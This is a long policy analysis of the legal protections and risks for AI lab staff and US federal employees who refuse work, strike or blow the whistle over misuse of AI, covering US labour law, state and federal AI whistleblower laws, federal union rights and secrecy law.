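Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act (1935) gives private employees the right to act together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity, and employers may not dismiss, demote or threaten employees for it. An action is concerted if an employee takes it with colleagues, on their behalf, or to get them to join. An engineer who emails her team to propose a joint objection meets this test even if nobody replies, but quietly refusing for the sake of her own conscience would not be concerted.

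The Act doesn't cover independent contractors or government employees, and a separate law forbids government employees to strike. It also excludes supervisors, who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others, and managers, who set company policy. Nearly all the directors and vice presidents who signed Google's letter against classified work were probably supervisors or managers, and team leaders such as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks at Anthropic probably are too. A lab can therefore, without breaking this law, dismiss many of the people who would be hardest to replace.

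The remedies are also weak for well-paid staff. An employee cannot sue under section 7. She must file a charge within six months with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act. The Board's general counsel then decides whether to prosecute. If she wins, the Board can order her employer to take her back and pay her lost wages, minus what she earned elsewhere, but it cannot fine the company.

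Suppose a frontier lab dismisses an engineer who earns $500,000 a year. She finds a job at $480,000 after two months and wins her case after two years. She lost about $83,000 while out of work and another $37,000 in lower pay. Not counting any claim for lost shares, the lab owes her about $120,000, which is a negligible expense for a frontier lab.

Since a 1938 Supreme Court ruling, employers have been free to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions, although strikers can return as jobs open up. This makes it easier for a lab to keep a project above its minimum workforce.

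### Three protests, three answers

The law most clearly protects employees who walk out over unsafe conditions at work. On a very cold day in January 1959, seven men left a Baltimore machine shop because the furnace had failed, and their employer dismissed them. In NLRB v. Washington Aluminum (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that section 7 protected them, although they had no union and had made no specific demand before leaving. The protection did not depend on whether walking out was wise. Technicians who leave a data centre because of dangerous wiring would have the same protection.

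It is doubtful that the law protects employees who protest against a military contract. In the leading case, Eastex v. NLRB (1978), a Texas paper company had stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter. The newsletter urged them to oppose an anti-union clause in the state constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Supreme Court sided with the employees, holding that workers can try to improve their position through politics as well as by bargaining with their employer. But it warned that the connection between an activity and workers' interests as employees can become too "attenuated" for the law to protect the activity.

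A minimum wage affects what workers earn, but the Pentagon's use of Gemini has a much less obvious effect on a Google engineer who improves the model's grammar. An engineer assigned to install the model on a classified network has a better argument that the contract affects her work, because it changes her duties and she may need a security clearance. Staff could strengthen their case by demanding something for themselves, such as the right to transfer off military projects without penalty, but an employer would reply that the demand was a pretext.

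Legal protection also depends on how employees protest. The Supreme Court decided in 1939 that employers may dismiss workers who occupy the premises, so the Google employees who held a sit-in at the company's offices over Project Nimbus had a weak claim even if the law protected their cause. Colleagues dismissed after only watching had a stronger claim.

Employees who refuse to train a model because they think it endangers the public are probably unprotected. In a similar case in 2004, nursing home employees had called a state hotline about excessive heat. The Board held that section 7 did not cover them because they had acted for the residents' sake, not their own. AI researchers could not connect the danger to their employment just by arguing that they are also members of the public and that a model that killed everyone would affect their working conditions, because the same is true of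 everyone else. Staff who fear that an agent under test could seize their own accounts or equipment would have a stronger case.

Another disadvantage of refusing a single task is that the law protects it less than a full walkout, though it would be the most useful kind of collective refusal against a specific misuse. The Board has long held that employees may stop work altogether but may not stay on the payroll while choosing which of their duties to perform. The nine Google engineers who declined to build an air gap in 2018 would therefore have had less protection than if they had walked out, even though their refusal was less disruptive for everyone and limited to the work they opposed.

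Speaking publicly is risky too. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a pay dispute, handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Court considered the leaflets disloyal. Lab employees who call their company's model dangerous without connecting the danger to their own jobs could lose protection for the same reason.

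### A labour board that often cannot act

The Board needs three members to decide cases. President Trump dismissed one of them, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025, and the Board could not issue decisions for most of that year. It regained a quorum in December 2025, when the Senate confirmed two new members. But the term of its third member, David Prouty, ran only until 27 August 2026, so the Board would lose its quorum again without another appointment. Its regional offices can still bring cases when the Board lacks a quorum, but if an employer loses and appeals to the Board, the appeal cannot be decided until the quorum is restored.

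The best-known disputes at technology companies have ended without a Board ruling on whether staff may protest against what their company builds. In 2019 Google dismissed several activists, including some who had opposed working for the US border agency. The Board's prosecutors at first rejected the border protesters' claims. They took them up in 2021 under a new acting general counsel, but the case ended in settlements. Amazon also settled in 2021 with two office employees who had criticised conditions in its warehouses during the pandemic. Their claim was easier to make because section 7 covers employees who support other workers.

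SpaceX, the rocket company, went further and challenged the Board's structure. It had dismissed eight employees over a 2022 open letter that criticised Elon Musk's public behaviour and asked the company to enforce its harassment policy. When the Board's prosecutors brought a case, SpaceX sued, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court found that the Board's structure was probably unconstitutional. The Board dropped the case in February 2026, on the ground that SpaceX fell under the separate law for railways and airlines. SpaceX bought the AI lab xAI that month. An AI engineer who relies on section 7 today therefore needs a legal theory that the Board has not adopted, and the Board may not be able to decide her case.

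### OpenAI's exit terms and the right to warn

A company can also silence people after they leave. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. In May 2024, Vox reported that those who refused could lose shares they already owned, and that the agreement forbade them even to mention that it existed. This was harsher than the usual threat to unvested shares, because employees had already earned the shares they could lose.

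Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. Refusing put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down within days of the press coverage. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never used it. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

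On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

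- not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by taking away vested shares
- to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

The next month, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting wrongdoing. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing reports of possible securities law violations, but most dangers from AI have nothing to do with securities.

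Legislators have since granted some of the letter's requests. California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and forbids contracts that prevent protected reports. Employees still mostly lack the freedom to go public as a last resort. OpenAI's retreat also did nothing for people who leave a lab before their shares vest, as Coxon did.

### What AI staff may report, and to whom

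Four of the five laws and bills in the table, all but New York's, target AI developers specifically and contain or trigger whistleblower protections.

| Law | What a worker may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any employee: a breach of law, including SB 53. Safety staff: a catastrophic danger | State attorney general or other government agencies, supervisors, colleagues with authority to act | In force since January 2026 |
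| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as California | State attorney general, state emergency agency, federal authorities, supervisors, some colleagues | In force from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No provision of its own; general state law covers illegal acts and dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, under the general law | RAISE in force from January 2027; general law already in force |
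| European Union, AI Act | Breaches of the Act | The employer, national authorities or the European AI Office; the public in limited cases | Applies to contracts under EU law |
| US Congress, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Breaches of federal law; unaddressed dangers to public safety, health or national security; security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues with authority to act | Proposed |

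California's SB 53 gives some employees broader reporting rights than others. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee under a California contract may report a violation of law. This includes a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework, so staff can now report breaches of promises that were once voluntary. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, may report a danger that breaks no law. Nobody yet knows how many people that is, because a court could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed this group.

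This part of the law also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in as a test case, and think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the break-in and warned the government.

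Such provisions can be dropped before a law is final, as happened with New York's RAISE Act. In May 2025 the bill included protection against retaliation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The governor signed the act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the final law has no whistleblower provisions.

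Staff in New York may nevertheless be better protected than those in California. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees. It protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without requiring them to show that fifty people might die, and it also protects those who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. An engineer who declined to train a model she reasonably believed to be dangerous might have a claim under the law's wording that section 7 would not give her, though no court has tested this on frontier AI.

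In Illinois, staff may have some protection if they go to the press. SB 315 amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosure of any breach of the Act, and METR (2026) points out that this provision does not specify who may receive the disclosure. The EU's whistleblower directive explicitly protects public disclosure when earlier reports have brought no adequate response or when the danger is imminent. The EU also lists harmful manipulation among the major risks that developers must manage, which is closer to political misuse than anything on California's list. The directive does not apply to DeepMind's London staff on British contracts, but a 1998 British law protects workers who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to anyone's health or safety, and sometimes protects disclosure to the press.

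### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, sue the employer before a jury. A worker who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration.

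In July 2026 the bill was still in the Senate committee that received it when Grassley introduced it, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues called the proposal's best chance of a vote. A House draft of a broader AI law also contained a section on retaliation. Any version that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

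By December, three newer bills on frontier AI had drawn attention. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that none of them would override stronger state laws, so workers would keep California's protections if Congress passed one.

The main definition in Grassley's bill is weak because it covers a danger only if there has been a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill, but they argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an employer could point to almost any response, however superficial, and claim that the worker had no protection. They also note that the bill does not protect someone who refuses an illegal order or goes public, and does not mention shares among its remedies. The engineer who lost $120,000 in wages would receive $240,000 in double pay. If she also lost $1.5 million in unvested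 shares, she would still be far worse off unless a court added them to her damages, and the case law on unvested shares is unsettled.

Employees who depend on a work visa have even more to lose. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to forbid retaliation that affects a worker's immigration status. Such retaliation may frighten a worker more than losing her salary.

### Where the protections run out

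Retaliation is difficult to prove under any of these laws. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. California law and the federal bill make retaliation easier to prove by shifting much of the burden of proof to the employer once a worker shows that her report contributed to her dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further by having courts presume retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can prove otherwise.

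California can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation but up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. LawAI thinks the smaller fine will not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though an employee's own lawsuit might.

Talking to an outside evaluator is also risky. SB 53 lists government officials, supervisors and certain colleagues as permitted recipients of a report, but not organisations such as METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for such conversations. SB 53 would not clearly have protected them, even if California law governed his contract. Evaluators are usually unprotected too, because the lab does not employ them.

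Legislators wrote most of these rules with accidents and weapons in mind, and the rules fit deliberate misuse poorly. Suppose again that a chief executive's office asks an engineer to remove the safeguard that protects journalists' sources. Under California's SB 53, this is not a catastrophic risk, because nobody is likely to die. LawAI points out that a cyberattack would not count either, however much damage it did, if a person directed the model to carry it out. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

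The engineer's best approach is to look for a broken law or promise. If the lab's published framework says that it keeps the safeguard for every user, secretly removing it may violate SB 53, and she can report that to the state attorney general. If the executive plans to break into reporters' accounts, she can report an ordinary crime. But if he has found a lawful way to identify their sources and has not promised anyone that he won't use it, the law may not protect her if she reports him. These laws also would not let a contractor's employee give classified material to a journalist.

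### Strikes in Britain

British law applies a test similar to the one in Eastex, but stricter. A union can organise a strike without being liable for the employer's losses only if it holds a ballot and acts to further a "trade dispute". The dispute must be between workers and their own employer and relate wholly or mainly to matters such as pay, conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work. A strike by DeepMind staff to stop Google from supplying the Pentagon would probably fail this test.

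Judges have considered whether a union can turn a protest into a trade dispute by demanding a change to its members' contracts. In 1977, BBC technicians threatened to stop a broadcast of the FA Cup final from reaching South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. DeepMind staff could likewise demand a contractual right to decline military work. But in a later case a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute just by asking the employer to write its demand into the contract. The DeepMind demand would have the best chance of counting as a trade dispute if it came from engineers whom Google had assigned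 to military projects.

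## What may civilian federal employees refuse, and at what cost?

Federal employees can be imprisoned for striking, whereas private employees who strike over a military contract can be dismissed but not imprisoned. Individual federal employees do, however, have rights that most lab staff lack, including some protection when they report an abuse of power or refuse an order to break the law. The Trump administration has weakened several of the bodies that enforce those rights.

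### The strike ban

Federal law (5 U.S.C. 7311) bars anyone who takes part in a strike against the US government from holding a federal job. Striking is also a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1918, punishable by up to a year and a day in prison. A federal court upheld the ban in 1971 and interpreted striking as an actual refusal, together with others, to provide services to an employer. Analysts who jointly refused one task but did the rest of their work might fit that definition. Federal employee unions also may not call a slowdown.

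On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 air traffic controllers, roughly three quarters of the country's total, walked out over pay and hours. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and the government barred them from working as controllers again until 1993. Even a walkout of that size did not stop air traffic, because supervisors, military controllers and the colleagues who stayed kept well over half of scheduled flights running.

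The strike ban had failed 11 years earlier, in March 1970, when some 200,000 postal workers struck illegally for higher pay. President Nixon sent troops to sort mail in New York, but they could not do the work of experienced clerks, and the government raised the strikers' pay and dismissed nobody. A government cannot easily punish 200,000 people whose work it needs the next day. But a secret misuse of AI might need no more than ten employees, and the government could easily punish that many for refusing.

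### Bargaining rights and Executive Order 14251

In 1978 Congress gave most federal employees the right to join unions and bargain over their working conditions. It left out the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), so many of the people best placed to notice AI surveillance have never had this right. Other agencies kept the power to set their own mission and assign work, so their unions could not have negotiated a ban on using AI against the president's critics. A union can still help people who refuse by paying for a lawyer, taking a grievance to an outside arbitrator, and giving staff a way to reach each other that managers do not control.

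The 1978 statute also lets the president exclude an agency if its primary functions include intelligence, investigative or national security work and bargaining would be inconsistent with national security. Jimmy Carter first used this power in 1979, and every later president except Joe Biden has used it. Donald Trump used it far more widely in Executive Order 14251 of 27 March 2025. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, estimated that the order removed about two thirds of the federal workforce from the statute. The order covered nearly all of the Defense Department, but also the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs and, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Exclusions from the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes* (2026) notes, the Food and Drug Administration.

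A White House fact sheet complained that some unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda". Six unions sued, arguing that the president was punishing them for their lawsuits and criticism, and a judge in San Francisco suspended the order. Three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the suspension on 26 February 2026 in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. They assumed for the sake of argument that the unions had a basic case of retaliation, but found that the president would have issued the order anyway because he thought bargaining hampered agencies with national security work.

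The judges expressed no opinion on whether the president had exceeded his power under the 1978 statute, for example by treating environmental protection as national security work. They were also reviewing a temporary order on an incomplete record, and one of them, John Owens, wrote separately that the final result might differ. The judges sided with the unions on one point, letting them go straight to court without first asking the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which normally hears such disputes. This matters because the Authority has suspended cases involving the excluded agencies, as it confirmed in *International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers, AFL-CIO, Local 777 et. al* (2026).

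The unions may find it hard to win on the statute as well. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit upheld a smaller exclusion by Reagan, presuming that a president has used such a power properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. A trial judge in Washington found such evidence in 2025, partly in the fact sheet, but the D.C. Circuit suspended his ruling.

Agencies have meanwhile cancelled union contracts, with at least eight agencies and offices moving to do so between February and April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Nixes Slew of Bargaining Contracts in Treasury Union Purge* (2026). On 9 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department's units to end theirs within 24 hours, with limited exceptions, according to AFGE, the largest federal union. Courts have slowed some cancellations. In March, a judge restored the contract for more than 320,000 Veterans Affairs staff, but in October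 an appeals panel faulted a later order that had kept it in force (Wagner, *Appeals court seemingly OKs VA’s contested union contract expiration*, 2026). The Bureau of Prisons was still appealing similar rulings at the end of November (Wagner, *Bureau of Prisons appeals rulings blocking termination of union contracts*, 2026).

Congress could repeal the order. The House voted to do so by 231 to 195 in December 2025, with 20 Republicans in favour (Rep. Jared Golden's office, *Golden’s bill to restore federal workers’ collective bargaining rights passes House*, 2025). But House leaders dropped a narrower provision from that year's defence bill after the Senate resisted (Defense One, *Provision to protect DOD civilians’ union rights stripped from NDAA*, 2025). In the summer of 2026, the House passed its next defence bill, which would again restore bargaining at the Defense Department. AFGE noted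 that the bill still had to be reconciled with whatever the Senate passed.

### Reporting and refusing alone

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids agencies to punish most civil servants for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of any law, rule or regulation. It also protects reports of gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Because it covers abuse of authority, the Act is much more useful against misuse than California's AI law. An analyst whose agency used an AI model to compile a list of the president's critics could report this as abuse of authority even if it was not likely to cause any deaths.

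A civilian federal employee can usually go to the press too, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its disclosure. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some long flights despite a warning about hijackings. His agency later dismissed him for breaking its secrecy regulations. The Supreme Court sided with him in 2015, holding that an agency's own regulations cannot remove the protection of the Whistleblower Protection Act. By then he had been out of his job for almost nine years. The Act does not cover the intelligence agencies, which have separate rules.

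Another provision protects an employee who refuses an order that would require her to violate a law, rule or regulation. A reasonable belief that the order is illegal may not be enough, because the text refers only to orders that would actually require a violation. The usual rule in federal workplaces is to obey first and complain afterwards, so an employee who is wrong about the law can lose her job for insubordination.

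The analyst has a fairly good legal argument for refusing to compile the list. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their right to free speech. But it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement, so if her superior calls the list part of a security investigation, she has to judge whether that is true. If ten analysts receive the order, they would probably be safer refusing separately and citing the Privacy Act, since the agency could portray a joint refusal as a strike. But this makes it harder for hesitant colleagues to see how many others have refused.

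A civil servant can resign at any time, and she has no unvested shares to lose. But if she resigns voluntarily, she generally gives up the right to appeal she would have had if dismissed.

### Weaker enforcement

An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates, and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order her agency to take her back. *The Censorship Machine* (Curlee, 2026) reports that the Board received more than 20,000 appeals in fiscal 2025, four times its normal number. The president dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in 2025, and the office then dropped the cases of more than 2,000 recent hires whom agencies had fired in large groups.

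Senior officials have lost some rights. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, finalised Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career staff who influence policy. People in it cannot appeal against dismissal. Curlee puts the expected total at 50,000 positions, and Trump moved the first 8,000 or so into the category in June, nearly all of them at or above the top grade of the ordinary pay scale. The whistleblower statute also exempts policy-making posts, so these officials must rely on their own agencies to enforce the ban on retaliation. An official who reports her agency's leaders may therefore have to rely on their subordinates for protection.

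The administration has also claimed that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, lets it dismiss some staff despite the protections Congress gave them. In June, the federal appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions agreed to have all its judges hear a challenge (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). If the government wins on broad grounds, Congress may be unable to restore the lost protections with a new law.

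### A nondisclosure agreement for everyone

National security staff have long signed agreements to protect classified information. In May 2026, OPM (2026) proposed an agreement that any agency could ask all its staff to sign. It covers "all non-public, confidential, or proprietary information", including internal operations and discussions that precede a decision. OPM cited leaks about immigration raids and the military raid on Venezuela, and it said these leaks had endangered agents and troops.

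OPM's *A well-functioning organization* argues that officials will not debate frankly if colleagues may leak every draft, and that companies and even the Supreme Court ask employees to sign agreements similar to the proposed form. It says the form would add no new restrictions and leave whistleblower protections intact.

Protect Democracy (2026) and other groups opposed the plan in a letter, calling it an unconstitutional restraint on speech. They argued that the definition is so vague that employees will keep quiet even about things they may lawfully disclose, and that someone who breaks the agreement might be prosecuted for a false statement. According to the letter, the duties would last five years after an employee leaves. Curlee warns that refusing to sign could lead to removal and a ban of up to three years from federal jobs under a related rule. In its notice, OPM left the consequences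 open and asked the public what agencies should do about people who refuse.

OPM is right that officials need some privacy to think and that the agreement cannot override a statute. But misuse usually begins as a plan, and the agreement would cover a draft plan to monitor the president's critics. An analyst who saw the draft might not know whether it was already an abuse of authority, and having signed a promise of silence would give her another reason to wait. The NSA's experience is also a concern, because a watchdog found that the agency's existing agreements do not comply with whistleblower law, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Watchdog*.

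OPM received more than 30,000 comments on its plan to make federal employees sign a nondisclosure agreement (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan*). In mid-November the agreement was still a proposal, and two House Democrats had introduced a bill to deny it funding (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*).

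### What did the Adams resignations stop?

In September 2024 federal prosecutors charged Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, with bribery and other crimes. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered them to drop the case, though he wanted to keep the option of bringing the charges again. He said the prosecution was interfering with Adams's re-election campaign and his help with immigration enforcement.

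Danielle Sassoon, the acting chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, refused to drop the case against Adams and resigned on Thursday. In a letter to the attorney general, she wrote that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help on immigration in return for the dismissal. The lawyers denied this. Bove moved the case to the Justice Department's anti-corruption section in Washington, where several more lawyers resigned. At least seven prosecutors had quit by Friday.

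That day Bove told the section's remaining lawyers, about 20 people, to find someone to sign the request to drop the case. One veteran agreed, reportedly to spare his colleagues. Bove signed too, and the department filed the request that evening. The lawyers could have denied Bove a signature from the section only if every one of them had refused, and even then he could have signed without them.

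The resignations therefore delayed the request by a few days at most. But Sassoon's letter made the alleged bargain public before the judge, Dale Ho, ruled on the request. In April Ho decided that he could not force the government to prosecute. He wrote that "everything here smacks of a bargain" and dismissed the charges permanently, so the administration could no longer threaten to revive them if Adams displeased it. An outside lawyer had also recommended permanent dismissal to Ho, so the prosecutors deserve only part of the credit. Bove suffered little for the affair, and the Senate confirmed him as a federal appeals judge that July.

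Prosecutors have more leverage when their leaders want to bring a case than when they want to drop one, because bringing a case takes evidence, witnesses and months of work. In September 2025 Erik Siebert, the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, left under pressure after resisting charges against two of the president's critics. His replacement, Lindsey Halligan, had never prosecuted a case, but she obtained the indictments herself. Siebert's refusal did not prevent the charges, but it led the administration to rely on Halligan, and in November a judge dismissed both indictments because the government had appointed her unlawfully.

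### Why do dismissed officials stay silent?

Sassoon could explain herself in public, and she had an excellent record to take to a private employer. Julia Curlee argues that most national security officials are not in a position to do the same. Curlee, who was a CIA analyst for much of her career, lost her post on the White House's National Security Council staff in April 2025. She contrasts the thousands of national security professionals whom the administration has driven out with the handful who have criticised it under their own names.

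According to Curlee, an official who objects can stay and argue, move to the private sector, or speak out from a university or charity, but the administration has made each option risky. Those who stay have seen the administration dismiss colleagues for unwelcome analysis. Those who leave often depend on contractors that rely on federal money, and the government can withdraw the clearance they need. The chief executive of SAIC, a large contractor, acknowledged fearing that the White House would hold it against the company if it hired former senior officials. Charities worry about investigations, though Curlee concedes that the government has not revoked any organisation's tax exemption.

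Curlee is a party to these events. The White House dismissed her, she then applied for jobs for nine months without an interview, and her essay promotes the kind of fellowship that now pays her. Her comparison is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those who lost their jobs may have had no wrongdoing to report or may have agreed with the administration's policies. Still, her explanation fits Kuran's account of hidden preferences. She describes overhearing a conversation between two CIA officers, one of whom said she planned to keep her mouth shut and look for work at a defence company.

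An AI engineer in a government agency probably has better job prospects than an expert on Russian politics, since many companies outside the defence industry would hire her. But if she wants to keep working on military AI, nearly every possible employer will depend on the government she has criticised.

### Does resistance subvert democracy?

Bove accused Sassoon of claiming a right to interpret the Constitution against the policies of an elected president. His argument is serious because voters chose the president and can remove him, while nobody elected the prosecutors. If career officials block policies they dislike, elections change less than voters intended, and officials could use the same power against a president of either party. The sociologist Max Weber argued in 1919 that when a superior insists on an order an official thinks wrong, the official's honour lies in carrying it out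 as if he agreed with it. Trump's order reviving the new employment category similarly required staff to carry out his administration's policies faithfully, but not to support him personally.

The usual reply is that federal employees swear an oath to the Constitution, not the president. Congress is also elected, and an official who helps a president break its laws defeats the choice of the voters who elected it. Congress gave employees the right to refuse an order that would require them to break the law, so an official who refuses such an order is following a rule that elected representatives made.

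The harder problem is who decides what the law requires. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's opinions on legal questions as controlling. Someone has to settle disagreements among two million civilian employees, and a president cannot govern if each of them follows their own reading of the law. But if the president's reading is always final within the executive branch, officials can never refuse him on legal grounds, and the right Congress created gives no protection against the person most able to abuse power. A judge can overrule him, though perhaps only after staff have carried out the order.

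How an official resists also matters. Sassoon resigned openly and gave her reasons, and the administration still got its way within days, so it is hard to call her resignation a subversion of democracy. An official who stays and secretly delays a lawful immigration policy because she thinks it cruel is much harder to defend, since neither voters nor her superiors can tell what she is doing. If she refuses openly, her superiors can overrule or dismiss her, but a court or Congress may ask them why.

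## What do security clearances and secrecy law add?

Danielle Sassoon's resignation letter contained no classified facts. An official who objects to a secret programme can resign as Sassoon did, but she may go to prison if she tells a newspaper why. Secrecy law also makes collective refusal harder, because it bars her from telling colleagues outside the programme what she has refused to do.

### Getting a clearance

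A person can apply for a security clearance only if an agency or contractor sponsors her for a job that needs one. She fills in a long questionnaire about her past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check her answers and interview people who know her, and some agencies add a polygraph. Officials decide whether to trust her with confidential, secret or top secret information, and the government keeps checking her records for as long as she holds the clearance.

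An official briefing booklet, excerpted by The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, lists three requirements for access to classified information: a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement (Standard Form 312), and a need to know the particular information for one's work. An employee with a top secret clearance therefore can't browse other people's programmes. For information about intelligence sources and methods, and about some secret weapons, she needs additional approval and must sign more agreements.

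An employee who signs Form 312 promises never to give classified information to anyone without authority to receive it, and to ask first if she is unsure whether something is classified. She also signs over to the government any money she might earn from an unauthorised disclosure. These duties last for life unless the government releases her in writing. However, a clause in the form provides that it does not change whistleblower law.

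### Prepublication review

People who handle intelligence sources and methods also agree to prepublication review, in which officials check their writing for secrets before anyone else sees it. The duty continues after they leave and can cover speeches and fiction. Curlee submitted her essay about the silencing of officials to the CIA's reviewers, who she says remove only classified information.

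The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained nothing classified. The Court still ruled that he had broken a duty of trust and gave the government all his profits from the book, including about $60,000 he had received in advances. Three justices dissented, arguing that no statute or contract authorised this penalty.

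An author who submits a manuscript for review has some protection, because the Supreme Court has said that the CIA has to ask a judge to block publication if the two cannot agree on cuts. But a review can take months, so a warning about an imminent misuse may come too late.

### Crimes of disclosure

Prosecutors rely mainly on two statutes. The first, 18 U.S.C. 793, comes from the Espionage Act of 1917, which predates the modern classification system. It protects "information relating to the national defense", a phrase that courts interpret broadly. To convict someone who had lawful access to a document, prosecutors must prove that it contained such information and that she wilfully gave it to a person not entitled to receive it. If she passed on the information orally, they must also prove she had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Other parts of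 the section cover people who keep secret documents without permission. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

The second statute, 18 U.S.C. 798, dates from 1950 and covers codes and communications intelligence, which includes much of the NSA's work. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly and wilfully disclosed classified information of this kind to an unauthorised person, but not that the defendant had reason to expect harm. The maximum sentence is again ten years per count. Section 798 allows people to give such information to a congressional committee that lawfully demands it.

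Neither statute requires that a leaker took foreign money or wanted to hurt the country, and neither contains a public-interest defence. An analyst who exposes illegal surveillance therefore cannot ask a jury to acquit her on the grounds that the public needed to know. Judges usually keep evidence of good motives out of the trial, though they may consider it at sentencing. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst who leaked documents about drone strikes because he thought the strikes were wrong, was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021.

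The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal a crime. But wrongly classified information does not automatically become public, and an employee who discloses it without authorization takes the risk that a court will later disagree with her.

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 has lower penalties, with a maximum sentence of two years, but is stricter in one respect. A current or former member of the intelligence services commits a crime by disclosing any information about security or intelligence that she learned through her job, even if the disclosure does no damage. For other officials and government contractors, prosecutors generally have to prove damage.

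The British act has no public-interest defence either. The House of Lords confirmed this in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given information to a newspaper. The judges thought he could have taken his concerns to designated officials, or asked permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended a public-interest defence in 2020, but Parliament did not include one in the National Security Act 2023.

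### Why not let each official decide?

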